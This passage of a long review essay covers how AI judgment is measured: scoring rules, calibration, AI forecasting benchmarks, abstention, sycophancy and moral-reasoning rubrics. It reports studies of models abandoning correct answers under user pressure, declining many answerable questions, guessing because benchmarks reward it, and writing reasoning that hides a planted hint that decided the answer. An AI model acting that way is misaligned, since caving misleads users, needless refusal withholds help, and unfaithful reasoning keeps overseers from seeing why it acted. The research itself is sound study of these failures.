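| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.1 |
| 10% | 8.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 70% | 6.0 | 6.0 | 9.0 |

At a 1% threshold, A and B both recommend socks for everyone, while C leaves out 70 patients, two of whom fall. At 70%, A and B recommend moving nobody, while C moves 30 people, 12 of them unnecessarily. B's extra knowledge helps only at thresholds between about 3% and 60%, where B's advice differs from A's.

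The statistician Mark Schervish proved the general result in *A general method for comparing probability assessors* (1989). A proper score is a weighted average of losses like these over all possible thresholds. If m(c) is the weight on threshold c, the penalty for a forecast x is

∫ₓ¹ (1 − c) m(c) dc if the event happens, and ∫₀ˣ c m(c) dc if it does not.

In Levinstein's version, the weight m(c) is the probability of facing a decision with threshold c, multiplied by how much is at stake. If m(c) is always 2, the two integrals are (1 − x)² and x², which is the Brier score. If m(c) is 1/(c(1 − c)), they give the log score, which puts much more weight on thresholds near 0 and 1. The log score would give C an infinite penalty, because two patients fell after C gave them a 0% chance of falling.

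The theorem also holds in reverse, so every proper score has such a weighting, with a few technical exceptions. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) similarly states that a rule is proper only if it is the loss of some possible decision-maker. Someone who uses the Brier score is therefore treating all thresholds as equally important, whether they mean to or not, and few people's decisions fit that weighting. Levinstein notes that the difference between a 1% and a 0.01% chance of fire matters a lot to a homeowner deciding how much insurance to buy, but that nobody would act differently on one in a million than on one in ten million.

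Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017), in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, construct a medical example in which the Brier score ranks two tests wrongly. Of every 100 cancer patients, 20 have disease that has spread to nearby lymph nodes. Missing it leads to a recurrence, while removing the nodes does relatively little harm, so it makes sense to operate even when the probability of spread is low, perhaps 5%. A cautious test flags 59 patients and catches 19 of the 20, while a strict test flags 14 and catches 10. With results converted to calibrated probabilities, the strict test has the better Brier score, 0.117 against 0.139 (lower is better). But the cautious test has the higher net benefit (true positives minus false positives, with false positives weighted down because they do less harm), 0.169 against 0.098 at the 5% threshold.

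That comparison slightly understates the strict test's value, since it assumes that surgeons operate only on the patients it flags. The patients it doesn't flag still have a 12% risk, so a surgeon who followed the probabilities would operate on everyone. That raises the net benefit to 0.158, which is still lower than the cautious test's.

The same thing happens with real forecasts. In *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill*, Raeth and Ludwig (2025) compared a conventional weather model with a machine-learning one, using European forecasts for 2021. The two models had similar temperature scores on the usual measures. Raeth and Ludwig then simulated growers deciding whether to protect crops from frost. Compared with the conventional model, the machine-learning model's 15-day forecasts led to costs up to 15% lower for hardy crops, which die only in severe cold, but up to 11% higher for crops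 that die in mild cold. They invented the cost functions, so these percentages do not describe any actual farm, but the reversal came from changing the temperature that kills the crop by only a few degrees. In a wind-power task, where decisions depended on the whole range of wind speeds, the two models differed little, as one would expect if the usual scores are averages over many decisions.

As a fix for medicine, Flores and colleagues suggest averaging only over the thresholds and disease rates that doctors might plausibly face, and requiring calibration within that range. This seems like a good idea when we know roughly what the decision will be. But people ask a general-purpose AI adviser whether to take an umbrella and whether to have surgery, and no single weighting suits both decisions.

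### What has to come from outside

Schervish's theorem takes the thresholds as given. Records of who fell do not show how bad a fall is compared with a month on a ward the patient hates. In the house case, the father and daughter could agree there is an 80% chance that he will need full-time care within three years and still disagree about whether he should move, because he would move only if it were nearly certain and she thinks a 50% chance is enough. Neither threshold is a mistake about probability. A better forecast would settle the disagreement only if it were above his threshold or below hers.

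Good calibration on average can also hide poor calibration where it matters. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions from four forecasting platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. A plain average gives a question about a war the same weight as one about a film's box office.

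Calibration also doesn't measure whether a forecaster is answering the right questions. An adviser could forecast falls perfectly on a ward where the main danger was a mistake in the drug charts, and lose no marks. The choice of questions also affects the score. On a ward where one patient in 100 falls, someone who says 1% for everybody has a Brier score of about 0.01, roughly nine times better than B's, without any skill. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) makes the same point with a forecaster who is always right about whether the sun will rise, and concludes that one can only rank forecasters against each other.

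The standard theory also assumes that acting on a forecast does not change the outcome. Levinstein states this assumption and sets aside questions such as how likely you would be to get a promotion if you bribed your boss. But people who ask for advice usually want to know what will happen if they do one thing instead of another. If the nurses watch B's 30 patients closely and only six of them fall, B's 60% forecast will look badly calibrated even though the advice worked.

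### AI systems as forecasters in 2026

On questions that someone has already chosen and worded, the best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people. The forecasting site Metaculus regularly pits a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best bots. In the latest contest, reported in Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026), the professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a gap far too small to distinguish from luck (p = 0.935). They had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Individually, professionals still took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten a season earlier. The near-tie applies only to the best bots, since a team of all 274 trailed the professionals by about 12 points.

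Other evidence points the same way. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reports on a benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) disputes parity, arguing that an AI anchored to market prices will move with the market even when the market is overreacting to news, and that short-term questions limit what anyone can conclude. Good Judgment sells the forecasts of human superforecasters, so it has an interest in the answer. It also cited Metaculus professionals' large lead over AI, which has since disappeared. Its worry about short-term questions applies to both benchmarks, because a question has to resolve before anyone can score it.

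Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, agrees that AI has caught up on ordinary forecasting questions but lists other kinds on which it may still be behind. A conditional question asks how likely something is if something else happens first. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested these about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions, and the experts Alexander spoke to thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on them. Causal questions ask what an action would bring about, and they are harder still because nobody observes what would have happened otherwise. The institute is studying them with *Freeciv*, a strategy game that researchers can replay from a saved position with one thing changed. Advisers get both kinds of question, and nobody yet has a good way to score the answers.

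### Confidence in one's own answers

Someone using a chatbot often wants to know how far to trust a particular answer. That depends partly on metacognitive sensitivity, which is easy to confuse with calibration and measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) describes a hypothetical person who gives 100% confidence to every correct answer and 99% to every wrong one. This person has perfect sensitivity but terrible calibration. A system that is right 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence is well calibrated but has no sensitivity. Like adviser A, it gives its user no help in deciding which answers to check.

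A common measure of sensitivity is AUC2, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer got a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one (0.5 is chance level). But AUC2 also rises with accuracy. A system that finds a task easy has clear evidence for most of its answers and makes mistakes mainly on borderline cases, where its confidence is low, so it can score well without being especially good at self-assessment.

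Psychologists correct for this with a quantity called meta-d′. The starting point is d′, which measures how well someone tells two kinds of item apart:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. With 84% hits and 16% false alarms, d′ is about 2. Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need in order to produce the confidence ratings that the researchers actually saw. Dividing meta-d′ by d′ gives the M-ratio, the fraction of the available information that reaches the confidence ratings. A value of 1 means that none goes to waste.

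Servajean and Servajean gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508, all from 2025, three tasks: judging whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it. M-ratios ran from about 0.65 to about 0.90, so the models' confidence was informative but always fell short of the ideal. Across the results, AUC2 closely followed plain accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.9 between AUC2 and d′. DeepSeek on the positive-or-negative task had a higher AUC2 but a lower M-ratio than Mistral on the speech-or-writing task. The models are old now and the tasks are simple, so the results are weak evidence about current systems. The method matters more than the results, because a developer who reported a rising AUC2 might only be reporting that the model had become more accurate.

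### Why calibration makes the best case for the floor claim

The floor claim asks only that a part do some good without damaging anything more valuable, and calibration does well on both counts.

Calibration comes with a mathematical guarantee. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025) explains that people who act on calibrated forecasts have "no regret", whatever their goals are. Over the long run, they do at least as well as if they had picked the best single action and repeated it every time. On the ward, following A leads to exactly the same loss at every threshold as the better of two blanket policies, treating everyone or treating no one. Following C leads to a greater loss than that at 1% and at 70%, even though C has a better Brier score than A. So calibration protects people with unusual stakes in a way that a good average score does not. It also seems unusual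 among the parts of good judgment in that the adviser doesn't need to share the user's values, or even know them, because the user supplies the threshold.

Foster and Hart's correction removes the calibration error and leaves the sorting of cases as informative as before. Training on a proper score also gives a system no reason to exaggerate its doubts, whereas a reward for admitting ignorance does. Expected calibration error (ECE) does not guard against this exaggeration, so developers can improve calibration without damage only if they choose their measure with some care.

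This guarantee is weak, though. It holds only on average across predictions, as *On Calibration in Multi-Distribution Learning* (2024) stresses, and a blanket policy is a weak baseline. Suppose 30 of A's patients really have a 60% risk. A's forecast of 20% is calibrated for the ward as a whole, but a nurse who relies on it will treat those 30 exactly like everyone else.

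## Intellectual humility and when to hold firm

Calibration helps people judge how far to trust a system's answer, but it doesn't determine what the system should do when its confidence is low. A system that is 55% sure could answer anyway, say that it doesn't know, ask for a missing detail, or refer the question to someone better placed to answer it. If a user then disputes the answer, the system has to decide whether to change it. Intellectual humility means making these choices well. A well-calibrated system could still lack it if it never asked for details that would resolve its uncertainty.

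Researchers test each action differently, and the tester always has to know something beforehand.

| Action | Typical test | What the tester must already know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Abstaining | Factual questions, with "I don't know" allowed | The right answer |
| Asking | Questions with a detail missing | That the detail is missing |
| Deferring | A claim from a source with a stated track record | How far the source deserves trust |
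| Revising | A challenge to the system's first answer | The right answer, and whether the challenge gave a reason |

### Why guessing pays

Most tests of AI systems give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A system with any chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score if it guesses than if it admits ignorance, even when the question is a stranger's birthday and its chance is 1 in 365. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this scoring is a main reason why language models still make things up after developers have trained them not to. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) reports that four others gave none either.

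Kalai and colleagues propose taking points off for errors and telling the system how many. If a mistake costs k points, a guess is worth

p − (1 − p)k

on average, which is above zero only when p is greater than k/(1 + k). A tester who wants silence to be the better choice below a confidence of t therefore sets k = t/(1 − t). A penalty of 1 makes guessing worthwhile above 50% confidence, a penalty of 3 above 75%, and a penalty of 9 above 90%. (Kalai and colleagues print 2 for the 75% threshold, but their formula gives 3.) No single penalty suits every user and question, so they settle for thresholds that may be arbitrary, as long as the instructions state them.

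Even a small penalty for wrong answers can change which model scores higher. *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and almost never declined to answer. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined the rest. The older model scores higher on accuracy alone, but if a correct answer earns one point, the newer model scores higher once each error loses more than about 0.04 points.

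Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, built a 6,000-question test that deducts one point for each wrong answer. The best of the 36 models they tested scored 4.8 out of 100, and a system that refused every question would have come fourth with zero. Models have improved a great deal since. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which dropped questions that had become too easy, Gemini 4 Carbon comes first with 54. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, but comes third with 46 because it gives more wrong answers.

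A system can also abstain too much. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) compares a hypothetical model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right with one that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first makes far fewer errors, but the second is more useful to anyone who considers an error less than about 8.4 times as bad as a correct answer is good, which is equivalent to wanting an answer at some confidence level below about 89%. Among real models, *Know2Guess* (2026) found that Qwen3-8B declined every question that had no answer but also 36% of those that did. By contrast, Llama-3-8B declined only 11% of the unanswerable ones. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4, both from 2025, declined about half of all questions.

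### Hedging and asking

Instead of declining to answer, a system can answer and hedge. This would help users if the hedges marked the wrong answers, but *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that models hedged only 25% of their wrong answers and 11% of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged answers 40%, so the hedges were too weak a signal to be much use.

The same experiment included questions that left out who or what they were about. The models sometimes correctly asked for clarification. When they answered instead, they were wrong 52% of the time, and they mentioned the gap or said what they had assumed in only 27 of 471 answers.

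Vague wording can also hide a correction. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), which tested models in five languages and ran a study with 300 people, found that models often respond to false claims ambiguously, surrounding the correction with affirmative phrases. The structure and phrasing of the reply affected how well it corrected people's beliefs. Users may leave the conversation thinking the model agreed with them, even though it corrected the claim.

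### Giving way under pressure

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reviews studies in which asking a chat model "Are you sure?" made it drop between 10% and 80% of its correct answers, depending on the model and the wording. Among the newest models, OpenAI's never gave in to a user's insistence in 1,131 episodes of *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark that also covers robot control, but Claude Fable 5.2 sometimes did.

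A low rate of caving is not enough, because a system that never changed its mind would never cave. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, therefore tested both firmness and willingness to correct mistakes in four small open models. When a model's first answer was right, a simulated user suggested a wrong one and asked whether the model was sure. When its first answer was wrong, the model received a reference note with evidence for the right one. The models abandoned between 17% and 74% of their right answers and corrected between 54% and 64% of their wrong ones.

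Ma and colleagues then trained the models to keep correct answers under pressure. This reduced caving in 12 of 16 combinations of model and dataset. In nine of those 12, the model became worse at learning from evidence in at least one of the two ways the researchers presented it. In the worst case, caving fell by 33 points, but correction fell by about 50. Training for both goals together helped, but in seven of the 16 combinations it still failed to improve both.

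Larger models show the same pattern. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) gave models questions with a suggested answer that contradicted the model's own and was correct half of the time. Claude Opus 5 adopted the suggestion 21% of the time when it came from a user, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When it came from a credible source such as a textbook, the rates were 27% and 98%. Opus 5 was less likely to change its answer in general, and it hardly distinguished a user's unsupported opinion from a good source. Telling models in the prompt not to defer to the user also made them less responsive to credible sources.

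Shapira and colleagues think that models cave mainly because they treat a user's claim as stronger evidence than it is, and less because they want approval. Models deferred about as much when told that only an independent grader would see the answer. In two small open models, removing 1,000 of their billions of weights, chosen only for their role in caving, also made the models less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources.

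When a user challenges a model's answer, giving the model room to think seems to work better than telling it to stand firm. *Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) challenged Qwen3-4B on 1,000 multiple-choice questions with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and varied how long its reply could be. With at most 96 tokens (word pieces), the model corrected 12% of its wrong answers and abandoned 8% of its right ones. With 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43% and abandoned 14%, and its overall accuracy rose by 5.7 points. An instruction not to change its answer without a reason, tested only with short replies, made no measurable difference. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) likewise found that reasoning before answering reduces sycophancy, especially when the model's original answer was right.

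Whether a challenge helps depends on three numbers. If a is the model's initial accuracy, c the share of wrong answers it corrects and k the share of right answers it abandons, accuracy changes by

(1 − a)c − ak

so challenging the model helps only if a is below c/(c + k). For Qwen3-4B with long replies, that break-even point is 76%, and its initial accuracy was 66%. The two much smaller models in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) abandoned about 42% of their right answers and corrected only about 13% of their wrong ones. For them, the break-even point is below 25%, which is about what random guessing scores on a four-option test.

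### Who was right?

When a system changes its answer after an objection, accepting a good reason looks the same from the outside as giving in to insistence. Firmness and stubbornness also look alike. To score a change of mind as humble, evaluators therefore have to decide first who was right, or at least whether the objection was a good one.

A model's wording doesn't reliably show whether it was right to back down. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) searched models' defences of their reasoning for phrases such as "you're right", but 97% of the defences contained none, and in the rest the phrases didn't show whether the retreat was warranted or evasive. Tone can mislead as well. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026), Isley, Gaebler and colleagues had an AI rewrite replies that told people they had behaved badly in a quarrel, so that the replies engaged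 more with the person's point of view. The verdict stayed the same in 98% of cases, but common measures of "social sycophancy" rated the new versions as much more sycophantic. In a study with 200 people, participants preferred the rewritten replies and thought the person in the wrong would be more likely to listen to them.

Lee's experiments also show that the benefit of holding firm depends heavily on knowing whether the first answer was right. Lee adjusted Qwen3-4B's internal activations to make it more likely to keep its answers, which eliminated caving but also cut correction from 14% to 1.5%. Making the adjustment only when a predictor classified the first answer as right improved accuracy by at most 0.4 points. When Lee used the answer key instead of the predictor, the gain was 6.9 points.

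For factual questions, testers can write a script with a known answer, decide whether the simulated user offers evidence or just insists, and count the results. Ma and colleagues needed such scripts to show that training against caving damages something useful.

An answer key does not always show whether a change of mind was reasonable. Suppose a system is 70% sure of one of four options and gives each of the others 10%. A source that has been right on 90% of past questions names a different option. If the source's mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong options, Bayes' rule gives the source's option a 75% chance and the system's original answer 19%, so the system should switch. In this setting, it should switch whenever the source's record is better than its own confidence. If the tester had the source name that option because it was wrong, a score based only on the final answer would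 count this sensible switch as a failure. Shapira and colleagues therefore judge a revision by the support available at the time. The tester then has to decide how much support each message provides, which is easy when the message states a track record. It is harder with "I've worked in this field for years", one of the pressure phrases in *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), because in real life such experience is often a reason to listen.

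Models can also do well on scripts by recognising the type of message. When Ma and colleagues presented a reference note as the user's own claim, without changing its content, the share of wrong answers that the models corrected fell by 7 to 15 points. Success on factual scripts also may not carry over to advice. Shapira and colleagues found no consistent evidence that caving on facts shares a mechanism with excessive praise or with validating a user's moral views.

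In the house case, the daughter might answer the system's doubts by saying that it has never met her father and she sees him every day. This puts pressure on the system, but it is also evidence, and there is no known correct answer. To score the system's reply, a tester would first have to judge how much her knowledge should count, which is the kind of judgment the score was meant to replace.

Consistency tests, such as the one Forethought suggests for sycophancy, do not need an answer key, because a verdict that changes when only the user's opinion has changed is a bad sign whoever was right. Isley and colleagues use a related idea to improve replies. Their model settles on its own verdict before it writes a receptive answer, which makes it more receptive without making it more deferential. Someone using a consistency test still has to decide which changes should not affect the verdict,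 as in Piran's test for separating relevant changes from pressure. Consistency tests also cannot detect a system that is consistently wrong.

### Whether models monitor their own limits

To hold firm at the right times, a system needs some idea of when it is likely to be right. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) argue in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* that LLMs "lack metacognition entirely". In their view, a model has no internal monitor for uncertainty, so when it writes "I'm not sure" it is producing likely words rather than reporting an internal signal. They also argue that hallucination is unavoidable because a model, unlike a human, cannot withhold judgment and must always produce an output.

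The last step is mistaken, because "I don't know" is also an output. Models also seem somewhat more likely to decline when they don't know the answer. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini was right on 46% of the questions it answered, while o4-mini, which answered nearly everything, was right on 24%. If the newer model had declined at random, its accuracy over all questions should have been roughly half the older model's, but the two were almost the same. This comparison is only suggestive because the models are different. But the predictor in Lee's experiment, though too weak to guide the adjustments well, still ranked a right answer above a wrong one 81% of the time. Servajean and Servajean also found that confidence ratings were informative but less than ideal. Together, these results are good evidence of partial self-monitoring in the sense that matters for scoring.

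Reliable confidence may not be self-knowledge in a stronger sense. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) points out that a model could become more reliable by lowering its confidence whenever a question looks difficult, without using any information about itself. Psychologists face a similar problem when they use confidence ratings to measure metacognition in people. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a review of the field, leaves open whether models have genuine metacognition or are simulating patterns they have memorised.

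A system that becomes cautious only when a question looks hard will tend to miss questions that look easy but require it to ask for more information. In *Wrong with Confidence*, models hedged their wrong answers to questions with a missing referent about as often as their wrong answers to complete questions (27% against 22%, a difference that could be chance). This may not matter much to someone who wants only fewer confident errors.

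## Good deliberation and knowing when to stop

Thinking for longer can help. When Lee gave a small model more room to reply to a challenge, its accuracy rose. The quality of a system's deliberation is harder to measure than the accuracy of its answers. Two careful people can reach opposite conclusions about a moral dilemma, and their conclusions alone are little evidence of how well either of them thought, so testers grade the reasoning itself.

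### Rubrics for reasoning

Researchers usually grade deliberation with a rubric, a list of criteria that a grader checks one at a time. For *MoReBench*, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy to write rubrics for 1,000 dilemmas. In 59% of the dilemmas, the AI advises a person, such as someone wondering whether to eat an unappealing meal that a friend cooked to show they care. In the rest, the AI decides what to do itself, for example as a research agent that could get scarce medicine to sick children by bending the reporting rules.

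Each rubric has at least 20 criteria, for a total of 23,018. The experts weighted each criterion from +3 (critically important) to −3 (critically detrimental). An AI judge decides which criteria a response meets, and the score depends on the share of the total weight the response earns by meeting positive criteria and avoiding negative ones. Chiu and colleagues used this method to score the thinking traces, the working that a reasoning model writes before its answer, of 14 models from 2025.

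| Dimension | What its criteria check | Share of criteria | Satisfied on average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identifying | Names the relevant considerations | 39% | 53% |
| Clear process | Sets out supported reasoning in a systematic way | 13% | 54% |
| Logical process | Explains how the considerations interact and trade off | 24% | 48% |
| Helpful outcome | Clarifies the available actions and their implications | 16% | 50% |
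| Harmless outcome | Avoids illegal or harmful advice | 8% | 81% |

(The text of *MoReBench* gives lower averages for some dimensions, but these match the scores it lists for each model.)

Logical process is the closest of the five to deliberation, and models did worst on it. Their total scores also had almost no correlation with their results on tests of maths, coding and general reasoning. This gives some reason to treat deliberation as a separate part of judgment, but the scores may partly reflect how much text the judge had to read. Companies with closed models usually release only a summary of the thinking, while developers of open models release all of it. The open Qwen3 models came top and Google's closed Gemini 2.5 models came bottom.

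Length also affects scores within model families. The largest model did not score highest in any of the five families. Chiu and colleagues suggest that small models have to write out steps that large ones can work through internally, and each written step is another chance to meet a criterion. When they corrected for length, the largest model scored highest in four of the five.

To check whether the rubrics favour one conclusion, experts wrote high-quality reasoning of about 500 words for one course of action in each of 30 dilemmas, and other experts did the same for the alternative. The two sets of reasoning scored 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1, a difference that could easily be chance. Good human reasoning fell well short of full marks, so a model with a similar score may not be reasoning badly.

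In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) attribute much of the models' apparent weakness to the rubrics used to score them. The experts who wrote the rubrics were told to choose criteria that most good responses would meet, whatever line of argument they took. Zhu and Lazar had GPT-5.4 check 11,450 criteria against that instruction and Gemini 3.1 Pro review its changes. The two models rewrote 44% of the criteria, and the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3. Models also seem to know more than they include in their answers. When Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, wrote rubrics itself, they covered 86% of the experts' points, although its ordinary answers scored only 54.

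However, the new criteria hardly separate tiny models from large ones. The gap between the best and worst of the 13 models narrowed only from 11.7 points to 7.6, but the tiny Gemma 3 4B now scores 89.0, close to Claude Opus 4.6's 90.2. The new criteria are probably general enough for a competent stock answer to meet, though tiny models may deliberate almost as well as large ones. Zhu and Lazar accept that rubrics of this kind cannot test whether a recommendation follows from the considerations. A response could list everything that matters and then recommend something unrelated to the list.

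*Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* comes closer to this with a test that makes models defend their verdicts. A judge model identifies the type of argument, such as an argument from consequences, and asks questions suited to that type, such as how likely the consequences are. Judges then grade whether the defence is believable, relevant and sufficient. On 200 dilemmas, most of the nine models did well, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 failed at least one criterion in about half of their defences.

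The weak defences contained more words like "might". Under questioning, models rarely contradicted themselves and more often narrowed their claims. A model can lose marks for qualifying its view even when it is right to do so. If developers trained models on such a score, they could improve "deliberation" while making them less intellectually humble.

### Whether the written reasoning produced the answer

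All these tests grade the text a model writes. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that MoReBench and similar benchmarks do not examine the model's internal activity. If the written reasoning did not lead to the answer, a high score shows only that the model can write good reasoning.

Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it correctly describes what caused the answer. The argumentation study found a mild discrepancy between the models' reasoning and the explanations they then gave with their verdicts. In each of the eight models with readable reasoning, the explanation used a different type of argument from the reasoning on at least a fifth of the dilemmas. Arguments from consequences made up about 8% of the reasoning and 16% of the explanations. Someone who read only the explanations would think the models relied more on consequences,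 relative to values and rules, than their reasoning suggests.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews stronger evidence. In one experiment, researchers planted an answer in the prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, both from early 2025, usually chose it but acknowledged it only about 25% and 39% of the time, respectively. In another, a model was given a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. It wrote out a derivation ending in 4, but an analysis of its internal activity showed that it had worked backwards from the hint. Barez and colleagues cite an objection that tests with planted hints can overstate unfaithfulness, and they accept that an explanation can be faithful without mentioning every computation. But a faithful explanation should mention a planted answer that decides the outcome.

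How much a model's written reasoning affects its answer depends on how hard the question is for the model. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, inserted a wrong step into a model's reasoning and made it continue from there. Gemma 2 9B followed the error to a wrong answer 22% of the time on knowledge questions and, with the same kinds of error, 41% of the time on a harder set of reasoning problems. On school maths problems it followed only 4% of the errors, and usually reached the right answer without mentioning the mistake.

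Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, found something similar in two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to predict its final answer. On questions that mostly need recall, the probe could predict the answer long before the text revealed it. On graduate-level science questions, the text and the internal state changed much more closely together. Backtracking and sudden realisations occurred almost only in responses where the probe detected a large shift, so they were not just for show.

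When a model faces a moral dilemma, it may lean towards a verdict at once or need to work one out. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, on 100 stories whose narrators most people thought were in the wrong. They restarted the model many times from each step of its reasoning to see whether that step changed the probability of its final verdict. Without a hint, 58% of responses contained at least one step that made a real difference. When the prompt hinted that the narrator was not in the wrong, the model agreed with the hint 95% of the time, and only 15% of responses contained such a step.

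Readers cannot easily tell which steps in a model's reasoning affect its answer. In one of the maths problems that Du and colleagues studied, two sentences in which the model wondered whether it had made an error looked equally important. One had no effect, while the other raised the chance of reaching the model's final answer from 52% to 94%. When asked to pick out the steps that mattered, the best ready-made AI judge achieved about a ninth of the attainable score.

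*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent link between unfaithful reasoning and incorrect answers. A person seeking advice can also use a good list of considerations even if it had no effect on the AI's recommendation, so the floor claim still holds for advisers whose users read the reasoning. The proxy claim is weakened more. If the reasoning did not produce the verdict, its quality is weak evidence of what the system will decide next time, particularly when the system acts without anyone reading its reasoning.

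### The value of more thought

Good deliberation also has to end at the right time. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, build on a theory that Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed for AI around 1990, which treats thinking as an action with a price. Its value, known as the value of computation, is the expected improvement in one's choice minus the cost of thinking:

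value of thinking = E[worth of the best option after thinking] − worth of the best option now − cost

Here E[…] means the average over what the thinking might reveal. Suppose option A is worth 10 and option B has an expected worth of 8. There is a 0.1 probability that further thought would reveal B to be worth 14, and otherwise it would reveal B to be worth about 7.3. Without further thought, an agent picks A and gets 10. With it, the agent switches to B a tenth of the time and otherwise stays with A, which gives 0.1 × 14 + 0.9 × 10 = 10.4 on average. The gain is 0.4, so thinking is worthwhile if the time and effort it takes are worth 0.3, but not if they are worth 0.5.

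Nine times out of ten, the thinking would teach something true about B that changes nothing, and the formula gives this no value. The gain depends heavily on how close the options are. If A's worth changes and B's prospects stay the same, the gain before costs is as follows:

| Worth of A | Choice without further thought | Expected gain from thinking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | B | 0 |
| 7.5 | B | 0.15 |
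| 8 | Either | 0.6 |
| 10 | A | 0.4 |
| 13 | A | 0.1 |
| 14 | A | 0 |

Thinking further about a decision is most valuable when the options look equally good, and it is worthless when nothing you could learn would change your choice. This principle helps correct a flaw in rubrics, which give a response credit for raising a consideration even if it could not affect the decision.

Looking only one step ahead can mislead. Suppose it takes two steps to find out whether B is worth 14. Half the time, the first step shows that B is promising, which raises its expected worth to about 8.7. Otherwise, it shows that B is worth only 7.3. Neither result justifies switching from A, so the first step seems pointless. But if B is promising, the second step has a one in five chance of revealing that it is worth 14. If each step costs 0.1 and one takes the second only when B is promising, the plan gains 0.4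 on average and costs 0.15. The full definition in *Learning to select computations* (2017) therefore counts the gains and costs of all the later steps one would sensibly take.

Hay and colleagues prove that the average number of steps in an ideal deliberation is at most the gain from knowing everything divided by the amount each step reduces the payoff. If thinking could never gain more than 0.4 and each step reduces the payoff by 0.1, the average is at most four steps. A particular deliberation can still go on much longer, and the total reduction can even exceed what the decision is worth. When the evidence keeps balancing out, the thinker is back where they started, and the effort already spent is no reason to stop.

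### Deciding how long to think

The formula requires estimates, such as the one in ten chance in the example that B is worth 14, and making them takes thought too. Deciding properly whether an estimate is worth that thought requires another estimate, and so on without end. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) notes that an optimal solution to the problem of what to think about is intractable. A good reasoner who tried to find one would probably do worse than a reasoner who never considered the problem, because both would reach the same answer and the first would use more thought to get there. A limited amount of reasoning about what to think about can work better than either approach.

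In the 1950s, the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon proposed a way out that he called satisficing. A person sets a standard for what is good enough and takes the first option that meets it. With a standard of 9, someone who looks at A first takes it and never thinks about B. If thinking would have taken 0.3 off the value of the result, this person gives up an expected 0.1 but doesn't have to estimate anything about B. Setting the standard is difficult, since a standard of 12 would have ruled out A. Simon suggested that people raise it when good options are easy to find and lower it when they are not.

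Another answer is to use one-step estimates, where the thinker pretends that at most one more piece of thinking is possible and asks whether it would be worth doing. This rule takes little computation but tends to stop too early, as in the two-step example. Hay and colleagues show that it never continues when the ideal rule would stop.

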